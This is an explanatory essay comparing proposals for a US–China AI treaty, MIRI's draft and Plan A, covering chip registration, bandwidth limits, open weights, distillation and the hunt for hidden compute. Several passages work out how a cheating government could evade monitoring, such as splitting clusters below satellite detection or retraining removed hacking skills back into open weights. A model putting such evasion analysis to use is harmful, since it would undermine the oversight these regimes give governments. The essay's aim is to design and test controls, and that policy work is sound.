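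Under the AI Futures Project's Plan A, a proposed deal between the United States and China, chip factories, buyers and data centers would have to register, and reselling chips would require permission. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* compares this with American rules for addictive medicines such as Xanax, whose makers and sellers must register and accept inspections. It predicts that the rules would annoy the industry and raise chip prices by perhaps a few percent. The comparison works well for registration, but Plan A would also eventually let either government halt the chips in any registered data center. The comparison is weaker there because no foreign government can shut down an American pharmacy.

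Registered chips are easier to watch if they are in fewer places. Koopmanschap and Barten favor moving all of them to monitored sites, where inspectors could use cameras, measure power use and network traffic, and rerun some of the declared work to check it. If doubts remained, the operator could cut power to the whole site from one point. Large cloud companies already keep many of their chips in big data centers. Chips in universities, small companies and rented rooms would be harder to move, since someone would have to find space and power for them. Gathering chips also makes them easier to seize, so a government that quit the treaty could restart a very large cluster quickly.

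Destruction is the only one of these methods that removes the chips for good. But a single round of it buys little time:

| Share of chips destroyed | Delay if efficiency triples each year | Delay if it rises sixfold |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8 months | 5 months |
| 90% | 25 months | 15 months |

After that, effective compute would be back where it started, and governments would have to destroy the same share again to get the same delay. They would also have to make companies scrap equipment worth hundreds of billions of dollars, much of which is now used for ordinary work. Switching chips off under inspection costs less and is reversible, but if the treaty collapsed, owners could turn the chips back on and run the better algorithms found in the meantime.

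Governments could instead let companies keep their chips and limit what the chips do. Scher and Thiergart think one promising way is to restrict the connections between groups of chips. In their example, 128 chips exchange data quickly among themselves but have only a slow link to the outside. The link can carry short answers to users, but not the much larger updates that chips exchange when they train a big model together. Working alone, a group of 128 H100s at 30% utilization would need about ten months for a training run of 10^24 FLOP.

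Scher and Thiergart believe this would take only small changes to existing technology, and inspectors would not need to see any code. They also describe a tamper-resistant processor that engineers could attach to existing chips to check the chips' computations. In 2024 they estimated that one version could be ready in less than two years. Both ideas suit a treaty that must cover tens of millions of chips not designed to be inspected. The permitted groups would still have to shrink over time as algorithms improved.

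### Finding chips sold before the agreement

A register covers only the chips that owners declare, and the most worrying owners would be those who didn't declare theirs. In data from 2025, Epoch AI had matched 15.7 million of 20.2 million H100-equivalents to a named company. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving around a million with no known owner. If one group had all of these and ran them at 30% utilization, it could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in less than an hour.

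Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* also does not record where the chips are, and chip companies often deliver to firms that assemble servers rather than to the companies that will use the chips. Governments could track locations better by demanding sales and shipping records from every firm in the supply chain. These records would help least with chips already smuggled, which Epoch AI estimates at 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025.

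Inspectors would then have to look for the hidden sites themselves. What they could see depends on a site's size.

| H100-equivalents at one site | What an outside observer might notice |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | very large power use and cooling, difficult to hide but not impossible |
| 10,000 | big cooling towers that look out of place on a fairly small building |
| 1,000 | air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets |
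| 100 | a 12-meter container with ordinary air-conditioning units |

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can detect data centers down to about 10,000 H100s. They base this limit on one test, in which a program found every larger data center and missed all four smaller ones. None of the operators was trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out deliberately concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. A million missing H100-equivalents would fill a hundred sites of 10,000. Whistleblowers and purchase records may be more useful than satellites, because even a well-hidden site needs staff and equipment.

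Hidden chips wear out too, and a secret operator would struggle to replace them. At the rates assumed above, a hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s would shrink to about 6,200 in five years, but better algorithms would raise its effective compute to that of 1.5 million H100s today. This assumes the operator can get the best algorithms, which a small, isolated group may not be able to do.

### What a year of delay adds

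If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, companies will buy about 83 million H100-equivalents in 2027, and the total installed will rise from about 53 million to 136 million. If a treaty halted production a year later, the stock would start from that higher number and, at a loss rate of 9% a year, take ten years to fall back to 53 million. Growth may slow, since spending on AI chips and data centers is already close to $1 trillion a year. But even if sales in 2027 only matched those of 2026, the total would reach 86 million and take about five years to fall back to 53 million.

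Delay also makes the search harder. If the same share of chips stayed untraced, the number missing would grow from one million in 2025 to almost seven million by the end of 2027. Governments could avoid much of this difficulty by registering new chips now, before they agree on any limit. Most of the chips that will exist at the end of 2027 have not been sold yet, so a register opened at the start of that year could track more than half of them from the factory.

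## Trained models and distillation

A cap on chips or a halt in production slows the training of new models, but it leaves existing ones as they are. A developer has to train a model only once. Training DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, while writing a 10,000-token answer with it takes about 7 × 10^14, or one five-billionth as much. An H100 at 30% utilization can do that in less than three seconds.

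Once a company publishes a model's weights, nobody can get the copies back. The company can delete the original, and a government can ban the model at home, but copies on private disks or in other countries will still work.

### What it takes to run Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only about 104 billion of them for each token, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). This design, called a mixture of experts, saves computation but not memory, because all 2.8 trillion parameters must be loaded.

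The file for Kimi K3.1 Pro takes up about 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits per parameter, or 1.4 terabytes if each parameter is rounded to 4 bits (问舟, 2026, *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*). A gigabit internet connection can download the smaller version in about three hours. The download page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, lists two short commands, one to install the software and one to start the model.

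The hardware is harder to get. No single chip has enough memory. According to *Kimi K3*, a guide from the chip-rental company Vast.ai, one server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips can run Kimi K3, the previous model of the same size. Thunder Compute, another rental company, notes that H100s and H200s can also load K3, though they have to convert its 4-bit numbers as they run. Huawei has announced that its chips can run K3.1 Pro, so Chinese users don't need American chips.

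The largest cluster that MIRI's draft would leave unmonitored is sixteen H100s. They have 1.28 terabytes of memory, slightly too little for the 4-bit version of K3.1 Pro, one of the strongest open-weight models. Sixteen H200s do arithmetic at the same speed but have 2.26 terabytes, which is enough. If inspectors compared chips only by arithmetic speed, an unmonitored cluster could therefore run the model. At 20% utilization, it could generate at most about 15,000 tokens per second, enough for about 375 agents working at the average pace of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes agents.

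### How distillation works

Companies that keep their weights secret still sell access to their models, and other developers can train their own models on the answers. The developer writes or collects questions and has the stronger model, called the teacher, answer them, ideally showing its reasoning. The developer then discards bad answers and trains a second model, the student, on the rest.

In one early case, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages. The case comes from a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, published in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

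During training, the student predicts the teacher's answer one token at a time. The training process adjusts the student's weights to reduce

loss = −Σ log q(next token in the teacher's answer)

where q is the probability that the student gave to the token the teacher wrote. A developer who also has the teacher's weights can use more information, because the teacher assigns a probability p to every token it might have written. The loss at each position is then

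loss = Σ p(v) × log(p(v) / q(v))

summed over every token v in the vocabulary. It is zero when the student's probabilities match the teacher's exactly.

Nvidia researchers found that most of those probabilities are unnecessary. In *Effective Teacher Support for Reasoning Distillation*, Ghita and Desai (2026) trained Qwen3 students on only the teacher's top 0.01% of tokens at each position, about 15 out of 150,000. The students did as well on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge, as students trained on the whole vocabulary, and storing the teacher's scores in advance cut the time per training step by 38%. But the students' probabilities differed more from the teacher's, despite the equal test scores. A student from another model family needed the top 0.1%, because with less it failed to mark the end of its reasoning.

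### What the student learns

When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, it also released smaller models that it had made by training Alibaba's published Qwen2.5 models on R1's answers. Epoch AI compares the models' scores.

| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| 32B student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
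| 14B student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| 7B student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| 1.5B student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest model distilled from R1 kept most of R1's score on MATH, a set of competition problems. On the science questions in GPQA Diamond, it scored only slightly above the 25% expected from guessing.

About 4 billion tokens are enough to distill R1, according to Epoch AI. Training the 32B student model on them takes about 8 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly a five-thousandth of the compute used to train R1. Sixteen H100s at 30% utilization could do this in less than two days.

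That comparison makes distillation look more efficient than it was, because Alibaba had already pretrained the student. Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP. If the 32B version was trained on the same amount of text, it took about 3.8 × 10^24, nearly as much as R1. Distillation added reasoning to a model that Alibaba had given away, but it didn't replace the compute-heavy pretraining.

In newer experiments, too, students learned some things much better than others. *The Distillation Game* (2026) trained a small Llama model on reasoning written by GPT, Claude and Gemini models. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the student scored 52–55%, versus 3% when it trained on questions and final answers alone. On the harder MATH test, it scored only 12–16%, versus 11% when it trained without the reasoning.

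Distillation on this scale is cheap. In *Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026), collecting the teacher's answers took about 50 H100-hours and training the student took about 10, which comes to about $120 at $2 an hour. A more complex method, in which the student generates the answers and is trained on the teacher's assessment of them, took almost 200 H100-hours.

Epoch AI expects distilled models to do worse than their scores suggest on tasks unlike any test, and especially at recalling facts. It also doubts that copying answers is enough to make a model reason well in many settings, which usually requires reinforcement learning. It would be surprised if a distilled model kept the same broad range of abilities at a hundredth the size of the model it was trained to copy.

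### The accusations of September 2026

On September 8, 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) alleges that the companies had taken billions of tokens since late 2024 in violation of the American companies' terms of use, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. It calls distillation the core of their strategy and alleges that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. If that is true, anyone can now download a model with some of the capabilities of Anthropic's closed model.

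The advisory lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train V3 and R1, but GPT-5 came out about seven months after R1. The agencies may have meant later updates of the DeepSeek models.

China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a spokesperson said that distillation is a common and neutral technique and that some American companies have disclosed that they distill Chinese models. The ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies. In *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, Chan (2026) reported that the foreign ministry credited China's progress to "technological self-reliance".

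Chinese officials had been slightly more accommodating in private. At talks in Chengdu in July, they defended distillation as standard practice but were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, an American official told Reuters. They made no firm commitments. Distillation is legal, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to build competitors.

The two sides also disagree about how much distillation has helped. The American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it one of several factors, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

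The evidence fits the second view somewhat better. Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude, enough to improve post-training considerably but far less than the trillions of tokens used in pretraining. MiniMax and another Chinese company, Zhipu AI, also still spend much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, which they would hardly need to do if they could just copy. But distillation could still matter a great deal. Epoch AI estimates that it reduces the compute needed several-fold. A threefold reduction would be equal to about four months of progress at the growth rates used earlier to calculate China's lag. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, so this would be more than half the gap.

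The advisory recommends that American companies look for suspicious patterns of use and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. *Distillation Traps and Guards* suggests that altering answers could work. After about 140 H100-hours of extra training, a teacher model kept nearly all its accuracy, but student models that learned from it did badly on every test. Michael Kratsios, a White House adviser, had argued in April that distilled models may not hold their value as detection improves, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Better defenses would affect only future distillation, not models already trained.

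### How soon abilities reach ordinary computers

The best open-weight models are getting bigger. Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro have 2.8 trillion parameters, compared with 1.6 trillion for DeepSeek's largest, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. But the size needed for a given level of ability is shrinking, so abilities that first appear in a data center later become available on smaller machines.

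Prateek Puri, a researcher at RAND, compared scores for more than 5,000 open-weight models in *Small models, big threats* (2026) and found that the size needed to average 35% on six tests fell about tenfold in a year. If that rate applied to K3.1 Pro, a model with its present abilities would fit in a desktop computer with 512 gigabytes of memory after about five months, and on a graphics card with 32 gigabytes after about 20 months. These estimates are loose, because nearly all the models in Puri's data were far from the frontier (the highest score was 52%) and developers may have tuned some of them for the tests.

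Expensive desktop computers can already run some large models. Alpha Insights, a blog, quotes a user who ran the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.5 at 24 tokens per second on two linked Apple desktops in January 2026. This is only one user's report, but the speed is plausible because K2.5 uses only 32 billion parameters per token.

Puri also estimated how much computing power a criminal or propagandist would need. The estimates drew on historical cases, including automated political posts around the Brexit vote and an email scam that cost companies millions of dollars. Puri divided each case into tasks such as writing posts, making images or cloning a voice, then ran those tasks on an older Nvidia chip, the V100, using models with fewer than 30 billion parameters. Most of the simulated campaigns could run on one V100 or a high-end Apple desktop, neither subject to American export controls. Ten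 V100s, which cost a few thousand dollars secondhand, provided more computing power than the highest estimate for any campaign.

The study measures the compute for such a campaign but doesn't prove that the campaign would succeed. Puri acknowledges that models this small may not yet be good enough for all of these tasks, though other researchers have found that some 7-billion-parameter models are more persuasive about politics than human writers. Most of the harms are also fraud and disinformation, which a treaty on the most powerful AI systems isn't meant to prevent.

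Lowering compute thresholds would not solve this problem either. Puri found that ordinary work, such as predicting protein shapes or transcribing customer calls, takes more computing power than any of the harmful campaigns. A limit low enough to stop the scams would also block legitimate work at hospitals and call centers.

### A floor under capability, and how it rises

People can accept all of this and still support hardware limits. Published weights set a minimum for what people can do with AI, but if nobody trained a better model, that minimum would stay at what K3.1 Pro could do in November 2026. Distillation spreads existing abilities without creating a stronger teacher, and in the R1 experiment every student scored below R1. The minimum is also below the frontier. According to 问舟, K3.1 Pro ranked 13th in Agent Arena, which scores models by how well they do in real users' sessions.

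Running a model on a large scale still takes chips. At 20% utilization, 10 million copies of K3.1 Pro, each writing 41 tokens per second, would need about 430,000 H100s, not counting the compute needed to read input. A country that wanted that many AI workers would need large data centers that inspectors could find. But ten thousand copies, as many agents as OpenAI used on the Navier–Stokes problem, would need only about 430 H100s drawing roughly 0.6 megawatts, far too little for satellites to detect reliably.

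A model can also improve without a new pretraining run. K3.1 Pro is Kimi K3 with much more compute spent on post-training, mostly on reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of work, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. Moonshot released it 99 days after K3. It scored about 55 on the Artificial Analysis index, up from 44, according to Huxiu's *Kimi最大迷思是，它什么都想要，但卡是有限的* (2026).

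Post-training may not account for the whole gain. Moonshot also changed how some of the model's layers handle long texts and revised the data used between pretraining and post-training, according to a Korean summary, *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시* (2026). The model almost equaled Claude Opus 5.5 on a test of command-line programming, 65.7% to 66.4%, but did much worse than the closed models on two other tests. It scored 39.4% against their 65.8% on a set of very hard questions answered without tools, and 31.5% against their 65.0% at rebuilding whole programs. More post-training may not close those gaps if the missing ability has to come from pretraining.

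Moonshot has not disclosed how much compute the upgrade took, and reinforcement learning on a model this large is surely expensive. Others have improved smaller models for less. *Project Greenhouse* (2026) describes Thomson, a research project that reached frontier performance in August 2026 by further training two of Alibaba's open-weight models, with 35 billion and 397 billion parameters. The paper concludes that many kinds of institutions could do the same.

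Even a strict treaty might allow a lot of distillation. MIRI's draft treaty allows 10^23 FLOP for post-training. For a model that uses as many parameters per token as K3.1 Pro, that is enough to train on about 160 billion tokens, 40 times as many as it takes to distill R1. Training the 32B student takes 8 × 10^20 FLOP, less than a tenth of the threshold at which the draft requires approval for training runs.

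Anyone with the weights can also try to restore what a developer left out. Moonshot removed cyberattack material from K3.1 Pro's training before publishing the model, which lowered its score on Moonshot's own hacking test from 90.5% to 81.0%. The model kept most of the skill, and others could restore some of the rest with further training.

### What a treaty could still control

The most capable models are still unpublished, and a treaty could require companies to protect them. Limiting how fast data can leave a data center would make the models harder to steal. A thief would need 16 days to copy a 1.4-terabyte file over a link that carries one megabyte per second, which is plenty for text answers. The slow links that Scher and Thiergart propose between groups of chips to prevent large training runs could also slow theft.

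Governments could also require tests before a company publishes weights. K3.1 Pro was available as an online service for about 11 days before anyone could download it, and during that time Moonshot could still have withdrawn it. A treaty could lengthen that interval and let inspectors stop the release. This would hurt outside researchers, who depend on open-weight models. *Project Greenhouse* calls Alibaba's Qwen family the most common starting point for research on information retrieval. China and the United States would also give up different things, since the strongest open-weight models are Chinese and the strongest closed ones are American.

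Slowing the leading AI companies would leave others with weaker models to learn from. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue on this basis for American limits even without a Chinese agreement, since Chinese companies would have less capable models to distill and worse algorithms to steal. Companies can also limit distillation by offering their best models only to selected customers or by hiding the models' reasoning. In *The Distillation Game*, student models learned less from summaries of a teacher model's reasoning than from the full text, and generally least from final answers alone.

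Once a model's weights are published, a treaty can mainly limit how many copies run at once. That limit still matters because, as Ord argues, weights are worth less when good results take a lot of inference. Caps on total chips and inspections of large data centers could keep a government or company from secretly running millions of copies. They would not stop a small group from running a model on a few hundred unregistered chips, and the number of chips needed will keep falling as others get the same abilities from smaller models.

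## Two draft US–China agreements: banning algorithm research or publishing it

Two detailed proposals for a US–China agreement would register AI chips and monitor how their owners use them, but they differ on algorithm research. MIRI's draft treaty, from November 2025, would outlaw research that makes general-purpose AI more capable. Plan A, which a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project released in July 2026, would require companies to publish such research.

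| | MIRI's draft | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence (AI far better than people at every mental task) | none until it is safe, possibly for decades | a delay until 2040 |
| Chips | registration of clusters above 16 H100-equivalents | registration of nearly all chips |
| Training | no runs above 10^24 FLOP | a ceiling on capability that rises in steps |
| Algorithms | a ban on research that advances general capability | full publication |

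### How MIRI chose its numbers

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Because inspectors could not test for that ability in advance, the draft presumes that anyone who trains above its compute limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence.

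The main limit, 10^24 FLOP, is a third of what DeepSeek used for V3, which was near the state of the art in August 2025. MIRI didn't think models like V3 could cause a catastrophe on the scale it fears. It set the limit lower as a precaution, partly because it expected a treaty to need one or two years to take effect. A run of 10^24 FLOP would match V3 after one year at the threefold yearly improvement MIRI assumes, or after seven months at the sixfold rate estimated for the most capable finished models. So the limit would probably allow models better than V3 by the time the treaty took effect.

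Developers would have to show inspectors all their code and training data before a training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would have to approve the run in writing. Models trained with 10^22 FLOP have so far seemed harmless. Sixteen H100s need about a week to do that much computation, so hobbyists are unlikely to exceed the lower limit by accident.

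The draft's limit of 10^23 FLOP on post-training is meant for models that existed before the treaty. By mid-2025, companies had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and the weights of many are public. MIRI thinks governments can still prevent large modifications to these models.

Owners could keep up to 16 H100s unregistered. That many chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals own a larger cluster. A higher limit would let more training go undetected, but a lower one would be harder to enforce because inspectors may struggle to find clusters of fewer than 100 chips. MIRI expects even a limit of 16 to be hard to enforce, and says it might have to drop to eight.

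The cluster rule also counts memory, which closes a gap left by counting only arithmetic speed. Any group of chips with more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total must be registered, including the sixteen H200s that could run Kimi K3.1 Pro. Chips in different buildings count as one cluster if they work on a job together or are linked at more than 25 gigabits per second. Owners would have 120 days to register larger clusters and bring them under monitoring. Big data centers could stay where they are, but a university with 50 chips in a basement might have to move them and use them remotely.

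### What better algorithms do to a four-year margin

If sixteen H100s run at 50% of their rated speed, the time they need to reach the main limit is

10^24 / (16 × 10^15 × 0.5) ≈ 1.25 × 10^8 seconds ≈ 4 years

MIRI's own figure of two years assumes 8-bit numbers, which an H100 handles twice as fast. The draft gives no discount for lower precision.

Both figures are based on the methods available on the day of signing. With those methods, the figures look safe, since no company trains a model for two years, let alone four. But as methods improve, the same sixteen chips can train an equally capable model in less time.

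| Yearly fall in compute needed | At signing | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2-fold | 4 years | 3.3 years | 2.8 years | 2.3 years |
| 3-fold | 4 years | 16 months | 5 months | 8 weeks |
| 6-fold | 4 years | 8 months | 6 weeks | 1 week |
| 16-fold | 4 years | 3 months | 6 days | 8 hours |

The 1.2-fold row is a guess at how much progress might remain if a research ban stopped most of it. In the other rows, the margin is nearly gone within three years.

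Inspectors could preserve the four years by lowering the number of chips that people may own without registering them. At the threefold rate, that limit would fall from 16 chips to five after one year, two after two years, and less than one after three. MIRI uses this argument to justify its research ban. Without the ban, inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers, which MIRI thinks may be impossible and would be wrong even if it worked.

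### Making the research illegal

MIRI concedes that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but argues for it here because progress comes in sudden jumps as well as steady improvements. It cites an estimate that the transformer alone was worth about two years of ordinary progress, and a similar jump could undermine the treaty before anyone noticed. Researchers might also discover a kind of AI that needs far fewer chips than today's, which would defeat a treaty that relies on counting them.

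The draft would restrict work on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on training across scattered sites that inspectors don't monitor, on making AI chips and on designing more efficient ones. It would still allow research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis or robots for specific tasks. An international office would decide which restricted projects could continue under monitoring and which had to stop. Governments would have to prevent people from funding, teaching or publishing prohibited research.

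The draft is also meant to make illegal discoveries hard to use. Any training run above 10^22 FLOP could use only methods on an approved list, and inspectors would read the code. Someone who found a better method in secret could try it without permission only in a smaller run or on hidden chips. MIRI is therefore betting that methods from before the treaty can't produce superintelligence with 10^24 FLOP, and that methods discovered illegally afterward can't produce it with 10^22 FLOP.

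The second bet depends on how well the ban works. If algorithms kept improving at the normal pace, a training run of 10^22 FLOP would match the results of a 10^24 FLOP run today after 4.2 years at the threefold rate, or 2.6 years at the sixfold rate. If the ban made each year's progress take four years, those times would increase to about 17 and 10 years. No one has measured how much a ban would slow research, so the factor of four is only an illustration.

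MIRI argues that governments could enforce a ban on algorithm research, despite widespread doubts, because few people have the skills to do it. It estimates that the top AI companies have roughly 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to building the best models. Governments could interview these people, keep track of where they work and place auditors in organizations that might break the rules. They could also pay the researchers to do other work. In 1994, governments set up the International Science and Technology Center to employ former Soviet weapons scientists on peaceful projects, partly so that they wouldn't sell their knowledge.

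People outside the 5,000 could also contribute. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions more have some technical knowledge. Barnett's study of past improvements found that the work doesn't always require much equipment. MIRI admits that a few researchers with ordinary computers could pursue a different approach to AI without anyone noticing.

A ban could still slow the field without catching everyone. Most researchers want a legal job, a salary and colleagues to talk to, and a secret group would lose the published results that nearly all AI researchers rely on. This makes a substantial slowdown plausible but leaves unclear what a determined government could do with a few hundred of its own experts.

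AI that does research is a bigger difficulty, because interviews and employment records only show what people are doing. Claude already leads part of Anthropic's research, and anyone with the hardware can run strong open-weight models. MIRI warned in 2025 that a research ban would be harder to verify if AI that can do AI research became widespread. Inspectors would then have to check what permitted models were working on, including models on clusters too small to require registration.

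American law may be another obstacle. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone produces it, even if that person never worked for the government. Courts have not settled whether this is constitutional. In 1979, the government tried to stop *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. A similar rule for AI would affect many more people, and much of what they know is already public.

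A ban would also leave governments with some dangerous knowledge. Researchers who accidentally discovered a prohibited method would have to report it to the international office, where every member has a representative. The United States and China, which have most of the world's chips, would then both know about methods that everyone else was forbidden to study. Each would have to trust that the other wasn't secretly using them.

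The draft would let the head of its technical body immediately lower a compute limit, reduce the maximum size of an unregistered cluster or widen the research ban if waiting posed a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless an executive council approved it. The council would start with two members, the United States and China, each with a veto. This process is much faster than amending a treaty, but a government that preferred looser limits could use its veto to let every emergency change expire.

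### Making the research public

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents Plan A as a year-by-year story. In the story, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, which would otherwise have arrived in 2030. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026), in the post announcing the scenario, also titled *AI 2040*, present it as what should happen, not what will.

Companies continue to train models under the deal, but only in data centers that both countries can inspect. The two governments set a ceiling on capability and raise it together. In the mid-2030s, they pause when AI reaches the level of the most gifted humans and use those systems to work on alignment, the problem of making AI reliably do what people intend. The methods are public, but the weights stay in guarded buildings with connections so slow that copying them out would take decades.

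Publication lets governments see what every company is working on and agree to forbid a method that looks dangerous. It also gives companies less reason to race for discoveries they can't keep to themselves. According to the plan, probably no one can stop algorithms from spreading, so it is better for both sides to know about them than to rely on secrecy.

The draft that calls for publishing algorithm research is still meant to keep algorithms from improving quickly. It would steer companies toward gaining ability mainly from larger training runs. In the formula E = C × A, publication gives everyone the same A, including a secret project, but it doesn't give that project more chips to raise C. If most progress comes from C, and nearly all new chips go to inspected sites, the secret project falls further behind each year even though it can read every paper.

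This is a clever answer to rising efficiency, but American companies would have to publish methods that now give them an advantage, and dozens of companies around the world would catch up. The AI Futures Project sees their catching up as a benefit because it fears that a single winner of the race could become powerful enough to take over the world, but companies that have spent billions of dollars on research may disagree.

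Governments also can't withdraw a published method after thousands of people have read about it, whereas they can lift a research ban that turns out to be unnecessary. Anyone with the weights of an existing model could use published methods to improve it, much as Moonshot improved Kimi K3. A ceiling that applies only in inspected data centers would not prevent such improvements elsewhere.

Some methods are harder to pass on than others. A new model design fits in a short paper, but a huge collection of practice tasks that a company uses to improve its model is hard for others to reproduce. Software written for one type of chip and methods that help only in very large runs are also hard to pass on. Plan A would encourage research of these kinds. That could keep a good deal of progress out of reach of hidden projects, provided regulators can tell in advance which kind of discovery a line of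 research will produce.

### How long hidden chips would stay behind

According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the AI Futures Project expects the two governments to locate 98.5% of existing chips. They would find the largest data centers by their size and power use, and trace most other chips through the sales records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. The plan assumes that a cheating government hides the remaining 1.5% of its compute and uses it to build dangerous military AI. The group calculates that this project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, contributed some of the text of Plan A but speaks only for himself.

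The 98.5% figure is optimistic compared with today's public data. Koopmanschap and Barten expected about a million of 20 million H100-equivalents, or 5%, to remain without a known owner. Governments could do better than outside researchers, but they would be looking for chips that another government was trying to hide.

In the version of the scenario where China cheats, its hidden project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents. The world has about 200 million at the start of 2029, and legal AI research uses roughly half of them, or about 200 times as much compute as the hidden project has.

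An earlier estimate of Anthropic's acceleration used a formula in which research progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. If that formula holds, a project with a two-hundredth of the compute and the same research labor would move about 11 times more slowly. A year of research would take about 11 years, which could account for a delay of a decade. The project would probably also have fewer researchers, which would slow it further.

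But that calculation assumes the hidden project makes all its own discoveries, whereas Plan A would give it everyone else's. Suppose instead that it does no research and only applies what others publish. The formula used earlier for China's lag, log(R) / log(g), then gives the years it needs to catch up with a fixed target. Here R is the target's effective compute divided by the hidden project's at the start, and g is the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency alone. The table uses two targets. The first is the legal research effort's effective compute at the start, for which R is 200. The second is the effective compute that effort would have reached a year later if the race had continued. Effective compute has recently grown about 30-fold a year, so R for this target is 6,000.

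| Yearly gain from published algorithms | Time to match the legal effort at the start | Time to match a further year of racing |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 13 years | 21 years |
| 2-fold | 8 years | 13 years |
| 3-fold | 5 years | 8 years |
| 6-fold | 3 years | 5 years |

The second target is closer to the scenario, in which superintelligence was about a year away. Published algorithms could improve no faster than about 2.4-fold a year if the hidden project is to be kept from reaching that target for ten years. For the first target, the maximum is 1.7-fold. Both are well below the sixfold estimate for the most capable finished models. These figures are rough, because a project that matches the compute of a whole research effort may not build what that effort would have built. They suggest that Plan A works only if governments slow algorithmic progress considerably, which MIRI's plan would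 also need to do. MIRI would use prohibitions and penalties, while the AI Futures Project would rely mainly on weaker incentives and joint decisions about which methods to allow.

Half a million chips would be difficult to hide for ten years. The project would need at least 50 separate sites to keep each one too small for satellites to detect reliably, and one informer could expose the project. Better inspection methods will probably make such a project even easier to find by the late 2030s. A smaller project would be harder to find, but it would start even further behind.

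Anthropic disclosed its low training compute five months after Plan A came out. At 30% utilization, 500,000 H100-equivalents could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP, more than most of the 2026 Claude models took, in about eight days. A hidden project of that size could easily do the final training run of a model like those, but it would lack the much larger amount of compute that companies use for experiments before that run. Under Plan A, it could read the results of many of those experiments instead of running them itself.

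The outside estimates of compute behind Plan A's margin may also have been too high. If they were three times too high, the hidden project would catch up about a year sooner at the threefold rate and seven months sooner at the sixfold rate. That error alone would still leave most of a ten-year margin.

Kaplan also says that better algorithms have been the main source of new capability in recent years, which is a bigger problem for Plan A. The plan is safest when progress comes mainly from chips, because hidden projects get better algorithms too. Governments would have to reverse the pattern Kaplan describes while thousands of researchers in many countries were reading and building on one another's work. They could try, for example, by approving large training runs and refusing permission for research on new methods. But if they refused often enough, Plan A would start to resemble MIRI's draft.

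In *Plan A*, Larsen (2026) admits to "tons of uncertainty" about the best strategy and asks others to study the proposal. How fast published methods would improve under the deal seems an obvious place to start.

The low training figures also support MIRI's view that a limit on compute needs a limit on research too, since 10^26 is only a hundred times the draft's main limit. However, the figures don't show that a research ban would work.

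### Starting and ending the limits

Either agreement would cause a large disruption if it started now, because both depend on knowing what registered chips are doing. Alexander thinks the monitoring technology could be ready in one or two years. MIRI cites an estimate of two to five years for built-in chip controls that could withstand a capable government. Until then, MIRI's draft relies on inspectors, cameras and measurements at the data centers, and owners would have to switch off any chips that inspectors couldn't check.

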